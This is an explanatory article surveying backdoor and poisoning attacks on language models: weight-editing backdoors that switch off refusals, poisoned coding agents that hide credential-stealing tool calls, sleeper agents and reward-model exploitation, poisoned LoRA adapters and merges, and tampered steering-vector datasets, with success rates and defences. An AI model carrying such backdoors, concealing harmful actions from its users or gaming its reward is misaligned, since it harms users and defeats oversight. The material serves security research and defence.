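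If a fact is a value that the model looks up with a key, changing the value should change the fact. To make the key $k_*$ retrieve a new value $v_*$, the simplest edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to the overlap between $k$ and $k_*$, so an edit to one fact can disturb many others. ROME uses statistics about ordinary keys to limit this disturbance.

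An attacker can use the same method with a trigger in place of the Space Needle. JailbreakEdit, for instance, associates the trigger with an agreeable opening such as "Sure". The weakness is that the model may agree and then not help. Yin and colleagues show a model with this backdoor responding to a request for ways to provoke hate crimes. It says yes, then lists ways to avoid provoking them.

Trodet and Yin et al. both justify editing partly by arguing that fine-tuning needs a lot of data and computing power. Paxton-Fear's ten examples make that argument look weak. Editing may still be attractive because it can do less damage to everything else the model does.

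### STEEREDIT

Yin and colleagues designed STEEREDIT to solve both the empty agreement and the disturbance to other inputs. It builds a steering vector into the weights and makes the trigger switch it on.

The target direction, $z$, is the refusal direction reversed: the mean hidden state on harmless prompts minus the mean on harmful ones, scaled to length 1. The attack then looks for an edited matrix $W' = W + \Delta$ that meets two conditions. Let the columns of $K$ be keys that the model computes when the trigger is present, in various contexts, and let the columns of $K_0$ be keys from clean prompts, both harmless and harmful. Then

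$$W'K = WK + \alpha Z \qquad\text{and}\qquad W'K_0 = WK_0$$

where every column of $Z$ is $z$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. According to the first condition, the trigger should add $\alpha z$ to the block's output, which is what steering would have done. According to the second, nothing should change on clean prompts.

Subtracting $WK_0$ from both sides reduces the second condition to $\Delta K_0 = 0$. Every row of $\Delta$ must therefore lie in the left null space of $K_0$, the set of vectors perpendicular to every clean key. Yin and colleagues compute a matrix $P$ that projects onto this space and consider only edits of the form $\tilde\Delta P$. Since $PK_0 = 0$, no such edit changes the clean outputs. They can then choose $\tilde\Delta$ to come as close as possible to the first condition while keeping the edit small.

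Suppose the clean keys are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,2,0)$ and the trigger's key is $(1,1,2)$. The third number is zero in both clean keys, so the null space is the third axis. An edit that adds $\alpha z$ times half the third number adds exactly $\alpha z$ for the trigger and nothing for the clean keys. If the trigger's key were $(1,1,0)$, no edit could do both. A new clean prompt with the key $(2,1,0.1)$ would receive $0.05\,\alpha z$, a slight push towards compliance that the attacker did not intend.

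The guarantee is similarly imperfect in a real model. Yin and colleagues estimate the clean keys from a finite sample, taking each at the last token of a prompt, and treat the smallest singular values as zero. They acknowledge that the constraint may be looser for prompts unlike their sample. Even so, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 2.3% of requests that lacked the trigger when the constraint was in place, compared with 63.7% when it was not.

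The table gives percentage results on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a rubric for judging the replies. Each cell shows the attack success rate with the trigger, then without it. For STEEREDIT and the best-scoring alternative, a third figure shows the fallback rate, which is the share of replies that open with apparent agreement but don't count as harmful help under the rubric.

| Model | Unmodified | STEEREDIT | Best-scoring alternative |
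|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 / 0.3 | 60.0 / 1.0 / 13.6 | DualEdit: 60.1 / 1.4 / 29.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 / 1.4 | 53.5 / 2.3 / 2.8 | Fine-tuning: 44.7 / 0.1 / 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9 / 4.9 | 45.7 / 6.3 / 11.1 | Fine-tuning: 51.6 / 0.8 / 16.4 |

DualEdit, another editing attack, was designed to reduce fallback. It narrowly beat STEEREDIT on Llama-2, and fine-tuning beat STEEREDIT on Qwen2.5. Across three further test sets, an alternative scored higher than STEEREDIT with the trigger in four of the 12 combinations of model and test. Besides the two in the table, fine-tuning scored higher on the Misuse test with Llama-3 (67.0% against 52.8%) and Qwen2.5 (73.9% against 67.3%). Yin and colleagues ran all the alternatives themselves, so other teams might get better results from them.

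STEEREDIT had the lowest fallback rate of any attack in all 12 combinations. This matters because an attack can make the model begin with agreement and still fail. On Llama-2, JailbreakEdit produced initial agreement on more triggered requests than STEEREDIT (81.1% versus 73.6%, adding the success and fallback rates) but succeeded on fewer (38.5% versus 60.0%). Some fallback has nothing to do with backdoors, however. The unmodified Qwen2.5 already had a fallback rate of 36.9%, which suggests that the keyword list used to detect agreement picks up many harmless replies.

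The edited models kept 97.0% to 98.6% of the original models' average scores on general ability. Their safety without the trigger was less consistent. On the DNA test, the edited Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 25.4% of requests that lacked the trigger, up from 17.8% for the original. Someone who could compare the two models might notice the increase.

Two filters that inspect incoming prompts also weakened the attack, cutting its success rate on Llama-3 from 53.5% to 14.5% and 10.6%. Yin and colleagues stress that these rates are still well above the clean model's 1.0%. But the better filter prevented about four-fifths of the successes, and the researchers admit that their trigger was simple.

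The models are small, and even the newest was nearly two years old when the paper appeared in July 2026. Llama 2 was released in 2023, and Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in 2024. Nothing in the method obviously depends on size, but these percentages may not apply to the much larger open-weight models now available.

Anyone who can edit an open-weight model can abliterate their own copy and ask it harmful questions directly. A hidden switch in somebody else's copy is therefore useful to an attacker only if that copy offers something more, such as access to private data or a company's name on the output.

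### Backdoors in coding agents

An attacker can do much more with a backdoored model when it runs as a coding agent. The agent runs inside a harness, software that gives the model tools, executes its tool calls and returns the results. If the backdoored model outputs a harmful tool call, the harness may execute it on the user's machine.

Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026) summarises a test that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, published on 6 October 2026. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 125 poisoned examples, spending less than $50 on computing. The model then requested a command that would steal credentials on all 50 prompts containing the trigger, and made the correct tool call on all 50 clean prompts. When the researchers connected the model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, dummy credentials reached their server.

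The backdoor didn't misfire on any of the fifty clean prompts, but its misfire rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the test doesn't establish that it would go unnoticed in long use. Caimito Agile Life points out that the researchers replaced Codex's default model with their own, and that the theft needed an environment that allowed both the command and the outgoing transfer. The demonstration used real software in a laboratory and exposed no flaw in OpenAI's models.

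slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, adds that the training adjusted about 43 million parameters, equal to 0.6% of the base model, and that the effect was concentrated in the later feed-forward layers. "Concentrated" may be too strong, since setting those layers' changes to zero only reduced the trigger's success from 100% to 77%.

ProjectDiscovery presented the test as a warning about abliterated models. People who use these models are good targets because they have already accepted a stranger's changes to the original weights, and a backdoor would be one more change among many.

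Syros and colleagues studied the same threat more thoroughly, with two open-weight models, three harnesses and three kinds of harmful action. The trigger arrives in material the agent reads while working, such as a file, so the user never has to type it. The highest attack success rate was 96.2%. The model can make the harmful call alongside its legitimate ones, finish the task and leave the harmful call out of its final reply.

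Fine-tuning on poisoned examples alone did not produce both a high attack success rate and good performance on ordinary coding, so the researchers added a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for solving them. Some of the resulting models did better than the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to choose them. The researchers also included copies of the poisoned examples without the trigger or the harmful call, to teach the model not to make the call when the trigger is absent. Lamerton and Roger's refusal examples served a similar purpose.

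The attack worked when the training examples taught the model to acknowledge the trigger in its written reasoning, but it almost disappeared when they didn't. Operators may therefore be able to detect the attack by reading or scanning the reasoning, even though the final reply looks harmless.

An attacker can also poison the training data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss poisoned datasets as well as finished models in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog. A company that fine-tunes a model itself instead of using someone else's finished one may still train on poisoned data from an outside source.

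### How close this comes to a goal

A backdoored coding agent can seem to have a purpose because it carries out several steps and adapts to the task around it, but the usual measure of success doesn't test for one. Syros and colleagues count a run as a success only if the model emits the specified call and the harness accepts it. A model with the goal of getting the user's credentials would count as a failure if it found its usual method blocked and tried another.

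In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models, including one that made a model write exploitable code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. Their main finding was that standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, did not reliably remove the backdoors. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The term "sleeper agent" can suggest more than the experiment found, because the researchers put the deceptive reasoning into the training themselves, and a model can repeat such reasoning without adopting the aim it describes.

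Later work often reuses the simplest of these models, which repeats one hostile sentence when the trigger appears. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds it, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a public version based on Llama-2-7B. Both models are useful for testing detectors, but they contain only a trigger and a fixed response.

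A second model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* learned to bring up whales when it saw a trigger. Its training data came from a teacher model that answered each question twice, once normally and once under a hidden instruction to bring up whales. The trained model has to find a fact or comparison about whales that suits each question, so the training planted something closer to an instruction than to a fixed piece of text.

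BadSeek, a modified version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, also contains an instruction, but it needs no trigger. Its creator, quoted by SoylentNews, changed only the first layer, so that later layers would compute as if the system prompt had asked for a malicious tag in web pages. This gives an attacker some of the flexibility of a hidden prompt without leaving anything in the prompt log. The instruction is still a rule about output, which the model can follow without a plan.

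Companies sometimes describe simple backdoors in grand terms. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* calls its backdoor a "hidden objective", although the behaviour it describes is data theft triggered by a set phrase.

Lamerton and Roger more carefully define a narrow secret loyalty as an objective that favours a particular person or group, but then specify it as a measurable increase in the probability of favourable outputs when some condition holds. Their politician experiment meets that definition and goes beyond a fixed trigger, but a model that had learned a broad habit and had no aim would also meet it.

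The best evidence of something like a goal comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model about flaws in the automated scorers used in training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other flaws that its training had never rewarded. A fixed trigger and response cannot explain this, but we would expect a model with a goal to choose new behaviour that serves the same end. However, the end here was a high score, and the experiment did not test whether the model would pursue an outside attacker's interests over a long task or look for another way when someone blocked it.

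## Backdoors in shared adapters

Few people have a reason to download a stranger's copy of Llama when they can get Meta's own. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers can get around this by using adapters. An adapter offers something the original model lacks, such as better answers to medical questions, and is easy to try. An adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model, according to an earlier version of the paper, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In May 2025 Hugging Face listed 1,909 adapters for Llama-2-7B, and 96% of them were LoRAs.

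### Why a small file is large enough

A LoRA leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4096 by 4096, then $B$ is 4096 by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by 4096, where $r$ is the rank. Changing every entry of $W$ independently would take $4096^2$ numbers, about 16.8 million. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together need $2\times 4096\times 16 = 131{,}072$ numbers, which is 128 times fewer.

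The saving restricts the kind of change an adapter can make, but a backdoor fits within the restriction. Let $a_i$ be the rows of $A$ and $b_i$ the columns of $B$. For an input $x$, the adapter adds

$$BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (a_i\cdot x)\,b_i$$

Each row measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input, and the adapter adds the matching column in proportion. A simple backdoor needs one row that responds to the trigger and one column to add. The worked example for STEEREDIT, which added $\alpha z$ times half the third number, was a rank-1 update with $a = (0, 0, \tfrac12)$ and $b = \alpha z$. A rank-1 update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers. Most adapters change several matrices in every layer, so they have room for both a backdoor and a useful skill.

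### How much poisoned data it takes

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct into a security filter. The filter labels each prompt as harmless or as a prompt injection, an attempt to slip instructions to a model inside other text. The clean training set had 546 examples. To poison it, Lelle added copies of some of the injection examples, relabeled as "harmless" and with a citation of one numbered internet standard placed in front as the trigger. A backdoor is unusually practical in such a filter because attackers write some of its input and can include the trigger themselves.

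The attack success rate is the share of 60 test injections that the filter passed as harmless when the trigger preceded them. With 10 poisoned examples, the rate was 1.7%, the same as for a clean adapter. Lelle then trained three adapters at each of several larger numbers of poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | As a share of the clean set | Mean success rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
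|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.7% | 31.1% | 8.6 |
| 19 | 3.5% | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 22 | 4.0% | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 4.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 4.4% | 93.9% | 6.4 |

The smallest ratio that worked reliably was 4.2%. Just below it, results varied so much between runs that 22 poisoned examples did worse on average than 21. Lelle attributes the variation to which injection examples the random draw picked. The experiment can't establish this, because the same random seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data.

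Poisoning hardly changed the filter's ordinary accuracy. A clean adapter labelled 95.7% of the 116 test prompts correctly, and one trained with 50 poisoned examples labelled 94.8% correctly, a difference of one prompt.

The percentage of poisoned examples that works for one adapter is a poor guide to others. In 2024 experiments by Liu and colleagues, poisoned examples equal to 1% to 2% of the training data were enough to backdoor Llama-2-7B, but that means 200 to 400 examples for a coding adapter trained on about 20,000. The adapter then inserted a chosen company's name into 85% of its answers on a chosen subject, while scoring 19.4% on a programming test, compared with 19.8% for a clean adapter. Model size also matters. When Lelle repeated the filter experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, five poisoned examples gave a success rate of 58%, although they had no effect on the smaller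 model.

An adapter's rank has some influence on how well a backdoor works. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor succeeded 52.8% of the time on average in rank-8 adapters and 100% of the time in adapters of rank 16 and 32. Ordinary accuracy was almost the same at all three ranks.

### Inputs that set the backdoor off by accident

A backdoor may respond to more than the trigger used in training. Lelle tested this by putting 42 different prefixes in front of the injections. In an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other standards from the same series worked 96% of the time, compared with 17% for citations in the same form to standards from other bodies and 3% for random rare phrases. The backdoor apparently depended much more on the abbreviation that names the series than on the form of the citation. It responded to a broader range of triggers as it became more reliable.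 With 20 poisoned examples, the training trigger worked 53% of the time and citations of other standards from the series worked 26% of the time.

An attacker can therefore vary the trigger. A tester will find the backdoor if they happen to cite any standard from the right series, but may miss it if they try only other citations.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapter instead responded to the trigger's first word, a common one. Any prefix that began with that word in lower case activated the backdoor about 90% of the time, and other prefixes about 5%, so ordinary users could activate it by accident. Lelle also tried a longer trigger made of everyday words on the original model. It worked 79.4% of the time on average with 25 poisoned examples and still worked after small changes in wording, but no other kind of prefix activated the backdoor. What activates a backdoor seems to depend on both the model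 and the trigger, and an attacker may not know what it is until after training.

### When a low rank gets in the way

An adapter's small size can make a backdoor harder to implant if the trigger closely resembles normal input. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *When LoRA Betrays* with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Their trigger was a common adjective followed by the name of an ordinary object. The adapter had to make the model draw the object when the adjective was absent and something unrelated when it was present.

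When poisoned examples made up 30% of the training data, ordinary training produced a backdoor that worked only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 4.9% on the larger XL version. MasqLoRA adds a training objective that moves the model's internal representation of the trigger towards that of the image the attacker wants, which raised the success rates to 99.8% and 99.6%. The usual score for how well images match their prompts was slightly lower than with a clean adapter, falling from 32.4 to 31.4 on v1.5 and from 32.6 to 32.0 on XL. On v1.5, the MasqLoRA adapter was nearly twice as large as the adapter trained without this objective. On XL it was only about 17% larger, yet success rose by about as much, so size alone can't explain the improvement.

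Lelle's filter did not have this difficulty, perhaps because a citation of a technical standard is very different from the text around it. *JailbreakLoRA* describes a related problem in language models, where the attack and the adapter's useful tasks interfere with each other during training.

### Poisoning an adapter without its training data

An attacker can also start from a useful adapter that someone else has published. The publisher often keeps the training data private, so the attacker cannot simply add poisoned examples to it and retrain. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage attack that does not need the original data.

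First, a language model writes inputs suited to the adapter's task, and the adapter supplies the outputs. The software keeps varying the inputs that activate new parts of the adapter, and stops when further inputs activate no new parts. This produced between 330 and 2,517 examples for the six adapters tested. Second, the attacker poisons up to 30% of these examples and trains a second adapter on them. This second adapter responds strongly to the trigger, but also to many inputs that don't contain it.

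The third stage blends the two adapters. Each of the $r$ inner dimensions of an adapter has its own weights $w_i$, and the blend is, in simplified notation,

$$w_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,w_i^{\text{clean}} + \lambda_i\,w_i^{\text{poisoned}}$$

Chen and colleagues choose $\lambda_i$ by scaling each dimension of the clean adapter up or down and measuring how much the outputs change. Dimensions that matter more to the normal task get a smaller $\lambda_i$, so they stay closer to the original. This method is the "causal-guided detoxifying" in the paper's title.

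The table shows the results. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears anyway.

| Adapter's task | Task measure | Clean → backdoored | Attack success | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | Accuracy | 93.1% → 95.4% | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| General chat | Text quality (MAUVE, up to 1) | 0.83 → 0.82 | 78.2% | 34.5% |
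| Masking personal information | Share of items masked | 95.7% → 96.3% | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Medical questions | Rating by a language model | 0.649 → 0.643 | 67.1% | 33.8% |
| Satirical news in Russian | Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.33 → 2.17 | 94.0% | 13.8% |
| Writing database queries | Valid queries | 93.6% → 93.1% | 94.5% | 25.8% |

A team that checked only the task scores would see almost no change, and in three cases a slight improvement. False triggers are a greater risk to the attacker. Chen and colleagues emphasise that their method cuts them by 50% to 70% compared with earlier attacks, but the chat and medical adapters still misbehaved on about a third of inputs without the trigger, which someone reading the replies might well notice. Lamerton and Roger's politician backdoor misfired far less often.

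The causal measurements also contribute less than the name suggests, since most of the benefit seems to come from blending the clean and poisoned adapters. A plain weighted average of the two, with enough weight on the poisoned one, had about the same success rate as the full method on the four adapters in this comparison. Its false trigger rate on the masking adapter was 31.9%, compared with 18.2% for the full method, but on the other three it was only about 3 to 7 points higher.

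### One backdoor added to many adapters

Chen and colleagues' method needs new data and new training for every adapter it poisons. LoRATK is designed to avoid that. Liu and colleagues train one adapter that contains only the backdoor, then add it to task adapters that other people have published for the same base model, with no further training:

$$W' = W + B_{\text{task}}A_{\text{task}} + B_{\text{backdoor}}A_{\text{backdoor}}$$

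The two updates can coexist partly because they often change different matrices. The backdoor adapter changes only the feed-forward blocks, while many shared adapters change only the attention blocks. In 2024 Liu and colleagues found that backdoors tend to end up in an adapter's feed-forward part. Deleting that part from a backdoored mathematics adapter cut the rate at which it inserted a planted name from 92.5% to 35% without lowering its mathematics score. This separation doesn't fully explain the coexistence, because LoRATK also succeeded 95% of the time with task adapters that change both kinds of block.

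The next table gives averages over three planted behaviours: complying with harmful requests, replying negatively and refusing to answer. The researchers used a different kind of trigger for each of the two models, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: task score | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Mistral-7B: task score | Mistral-7B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
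| Common-sense reasoning (eight tests) | 87.5% → 84.8% | 95.8% | 86.2% → 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 65.0% → 62.7% | 98.0% | 60.0% → 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 43.7% → 34.9% | 99.6% | 34.3% → 19.7% | 98.5% |

The loss on Llama's reasoning tests comes almost entirely from one uncommon type of task adapter, which scored 75.9% after merging, while the other four types scored about 87%. Programming scores fell far more, by a fifth on Llama and more than two-fifths on Mistral. A variant of the method kept Mistral's programming score at 26.3%, still a large loss.

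A user who knows how the original adapter performed will notice the drop in score, but one who knows only that unmodified Llama averages 70.4% on the reasoning tests will see that the altered adapter raises the average to 84.8%.

Attacks that rely on merging can also fail, and the evidence on how often is inconsistent. Both teams tested Fusion, an earlier method that adds a poisoned adapter to a clean one. Liu and colleagues measured average success rates of 90% to nearly 100% on Llama-3.1-8B, while Chen and colleagues got between 21% and 64% on their four main adapters. The teams used different adapters, triggers and planted behaviours, and neither explains the difference in results.

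### When the victim does the merging

Users often merge several fine-tuned models or adapters themselves to combine their skills. The simplest method averages them. If $n$ models share the base weights $W$ and model $j$ differs from them by $\Delta_j$, the merged weights are

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta_j$$

Averaging $n$ models shrinks a backdoor in one of them to $1/n$ of its strength, so the backdoor survives only if that fraction is still enough to work. In the earlier three-number example, the harmful request had a reading of 4.4 along the refusal direction, and anything below 3.3 looked harmless. If the trigger makes a backdoored model subtract 5 from that reading, averaging with three clean models reduces the subtraction to 1.25. This leaves a reading of 3.15, which still gets the request through. A backdoor that subtracted 3 would fail, because the reading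 after averaging would be 3.65.

Merging a backdoored model with others can dilute the backdoor, so attackers try to make it stronger or more robust before they publish the model. *BadMerging* (2024) showed that a single backdoored image model could compromise the merged result even when the attacker didn't know how the victim would merge it. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) extended the attack to language models and reports that the backdoor survived merging with models people use. *LoBAM* (2024) reports that existing attacks became too weak when the attacker trained a LoRA adapter, and strengthens them by amplifying the difference between a malicious and a benign version of the model. Defenders can also use dilution. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes averaging a suspect model with several others to weaken any backdoor, even if some of the others have different backdoors.

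Averaging can also create a backdoor that none of the separate models shows. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*From Purity to Peril*, 2025) designed MergeBackdoor, a training method that suppresses the planted behaviour in each model and makes it appear when they are merged. They tested it on image models, BERT (an older kind of text model) and large language models, using 12 datasets. The trigger worked no better than chance before merging and nearly 100% of the time afterwards.

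A simplified example shows how this is possible, though MergeBackdoor may work differently. Suppose one adapter adds 1 to an unused number in the hidden state, normally zero, whenever the trigger appears. A second adapter, in a later layer, multiplies that number by four and adds the result to the hidden state as a push towards compliance. Testing either adapter alone would not reveal the backdoor, because nothing else in the model reads the number or changes it from zero. When a user averages the two adapters, each runs at half strength, and the trigger produces a push of $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 4 = 1$.

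*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) applies the idea to safety training. Its attack, TrojanMerge, is designed to weaken the merged model's refusals without any trigger, so an ordinary safety test of the merged model could detect the change.

### A team that downloads one adapter

These threat models more often involve a single adapter than a merge of several components. A team downloads an adapter for a narrow job, runs a test set for that job and, if the score is good, merges the adapter into its model. The attacks differ in how much they require beyond this.

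| Attack | What the attacker must have | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle's poisoned filter | A useful adapter that the attacker trained | The attacker sends the filter a prompt containing the trigger |
| Chen and colleagues' blended adapter | Someone else's published adapter | The team picks the altered copy, and the trigger phrase or subject comes up |
| LoRATK | One backdoor adapter and other people's task adapters | The team picks an altered copy, and a user's prompt contains the trigger |
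| *Merge Hijacking* | One malicious model | The team merges it with other models |
| MergeBackdoor | Several matching components | The team chooses and merges the matching components |

Lelle's experiment matches the case most closely. It assumes a download, a routine accuracy test and a merge, and the attacker can deliver the trigger without the victim's help. However, it is reported in a single-author preprint and relies mainly on one small model and one dataset. Chen and colleagues have broader evidence and started from adapters already in circulation, but they didn't test whether anyone would choose the altered copies. Liu and colleagues give a plausible answer to that question for LoRATK, which is that an attacker can produce altered adapters easily enough to offer one for almost any task.

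Success rates may also fall on models the researchers didn't test. Li and colleagues reran published fine-tuning attacks under uniform conditions and found that the results depended heavily on the model. Some weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern ones, and a backdoor that reportedly transferred almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed entirely on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

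## Steering vectors and interpretability tools supplied by others

A malicious adapter changes a model's weights. People also share files that change a model's hidden states as it runs. The steering attacks described earlier required control of the serving software, but the publisher of such a file does not need that control, because users install the file themselves.

| Shared item | What it contains | What the user's software does with it |
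|---|---|---|
| Contrast dataset | Pairs of texts that differ in one trait | Runs the model on the texts and averages the differences to make a steering vector |
| Precomputed vector | The finished vector, sometimes with a recommended strength | Adds it to the hidden states |
| Steering plugin | Vectors, plus settings or code that decide when to add them | Applies those rules to the hidden states during each run |
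| Sparse autoencoder | Matrices that turn a hidden state into a list of features and back | Swaps the hidden state for the rebuilt version, often after turning a feature up or down |

### Poisoning the texts behind a vector

In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (June 2026), Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues show that computing a vector from the published texts, rather than trusting a stranger's copy, doesn't protect the user if an attacker has tampered with the texts. Their attacker publishes the texts, the vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that lets the user confirm that the vector came from the texts. The user recomputes the vector, reads the texts and tries the vector on harmless prompts before using it.

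Each pair in the dataset consists of the same prompt with and without a closing instruction, such as one to answer in lower case. The attacker leaves that instruction alone and replaces a few words elsewhere with close relatives. Let $r$ be the anti-refusal direction, which is the refusal direction reversed, and let $\tilde v$ be the vector that the altered texts produce. The attacker searches for replacements that maximise

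$$\cos(\tilde v, r) = \frac{\tilde v\cdot r}{\|\tilde v\|\,\|r\|}$$

The search replaced about 120 tokens across the 40 texts in a dataset, or 4% to 6% of the tokens it could have changed. Each replacement shifts the hidden state of one text slightly, and the shifts add up in the average. Most replacements looked natural, such as "write" to "describe" or "short" to "concise", but others were clumsy, such as "recipe" to "receipt". The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The clean vectors had cosines within 0.10 of zero, and the poisoned ones had average cosines of 0.22 to 0.59.

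The earlier three-number example shows why this is enough. The refusal direction was $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and a harmful request had a reading of 4.4 along it. Suppose the honest texts give a lower-case vector of $(0, 0, 3)$, which leaves that reading unchanged. The poisoned texts give $(-0.9, -1.2, 2.6)$, which has almost the same length but a cosine of 0.5 with the anti-refusal direction. Adding the poisoned vector lowers the reading from 4.4 to 2.9, which is below the midpoint of 3.3, so the request now looks harmless.

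Anyone who recomputes the vector from the poisoned texts will also get $(-0.9, -1.2, 2.6)$, because the publisher calculated it correctly from those texts. Recomputing would reveal if the publisher had swapped in a different vector, but to find the changes to the texts, the user would need the original wording, which they have never seen.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested vectors for four traits (Spanish, French, lower case and bold text) on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three language models judged the replies to 100 harmful requests by majority vote, counting incoherent text as safe. Across the eight combinations of trait and model, the poisoned vectors had attack success rates of 20% to 55%, which was 19 to 51 percentage points higher than clean vectors at the same strength. The largest rise was for lower case on Llama, from 4% to 55%, although that average comes from three runs that varied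 a good deal.

A trial on harmless prompts would reassure the user, because the advertised trait appeared about as often as with the clean vector. The two largest changes were improvements, of 11 and 8 points. The exception was the lower-case trait on Gemma, which appeared only 14% of the time even with the clean vector, so a careful user would have rejected that bundle anyway.

Reading the texts is a better check than the researchers' 1.8% detection rate suggests. Their automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts and none of the 320 clean ones. They treat the low rate as a failure of the audit, but the 960 texts made up 24 datasets, and one bizarre entry might be enough to make a user reject a dataset about lower-case letters. The audit would still have missed many of the datasets, since at least seven contained no flagged text.

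A simpler check, which the study did not try, is to compare the two texts in each pair directly. The attacker edits them separately, so the comparison would show that they differ by more than the closing instruction. This only works for datasets whose pairs are otherwise supposed to match word for word.

The researchers tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and they did not find out whether texts poisoned for one model also work on another. Larger models may not be any safer, since Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in their audit of ordinary steering vectors that the vectors' effect on jailbreak success grew with model size.

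### Removing the refusal component

A user who has estimated the refusal direction can filter an untrusted vector with the projection formula that Li, Fastowski and colleagues applied to ordinary vectors. In the example, this turns $(-0.9, -1.2, 2.6)$ into $(0, 0, 2.6)$, which keeps most of the push towards lower case and does not affect refusals.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues report that the filter cut the poisoned vectors' success rate by 27 points on average, closing about 82% of the gap between poisoned and clean vectors. In three of the eight combinations, the result was no worse than with a clean vector. The advertised trait changed by at most 9 points.

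The formula helped much less with ordinary vectors, which can weaken refusals in several ways. A poisoned vector probably does most of its damage through the one component the attacker added, so removing that component undoes most of the attack.

The defence therefore depends on knowing the harmful direction, and in this experiment the attacker and the defender used the same one. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker by capping how closely the vector could align with the anti-refusal direction. With this cap, the attack recovered at most 9% of its original gain on Llama's lower-case vector. That is encouraging, but the attacker was still using the direction that the defender was checking for.

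An attacker could aim at other directions that affect refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several that do so independently in Gemma 2 2B, though each additional one was less effective than the last. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of prompt. Most pairs had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing the first from a vector that points along the second leaves $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$ of the vector's component along the second. However, the paper also found that adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on refusals, so the differences between them may matter less than the geometry suggests. None of these studies tested a poisoned dataset aimed at a second direction.

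Xiong and colleagues have a remedy that doesn't require the user to know any direction, although they designed it for developers who build their own vectors. They built a vector from 50 harmless instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. This vector raised jailbreak success less than their original compliance vector did, and the model refused 1% of harmless requests, which was still fewer than it refused without steering. They did not test the remedy against poisoned texts.

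Both remedies protect refusals. Neither would catch a vector that shifts the model's opinions or recommendations and leaves its refusals intact.

### An audit of eight steering libraries

Users usually apply a shared vector through a library that reads the file and changes the model's hidden states. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports an audit of eight such libraries, including repeng, IBM's activation-steering and the control-vector feature of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. None checked a digital signature or a hash before loading a steering file. All eight let a file's vectors change any layer, with no limit on size, and none monitored what happened afterwards.

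The audit also found that four libraries may execute code when they load a file. The usual cause is pickle, a Python format for saving objects, whose files can contain instructions that run on loading. This flaw, which isn't specific to language models, is the most serious on the list because an attacker who can run code on the victim's machine has little need for a steering vector.

The count of four may be inaccurate. Yan and colleagues call all four libraries pickle-based, but their table lists the formats of one, EasySteer, as GGUF and JSON, which store plain data. They also mark rotalabs-steer as safe, although it uses the same `.pt` file type as a library they mark as unsafe. They don't explain either entry or say which versions they examined.

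Counting access to every layer as a vulnerability is also strange, because a steering library is meant to change hidden states. The missing size limit and file checks are more useful findings, because maintainers could add both without breaking anything.

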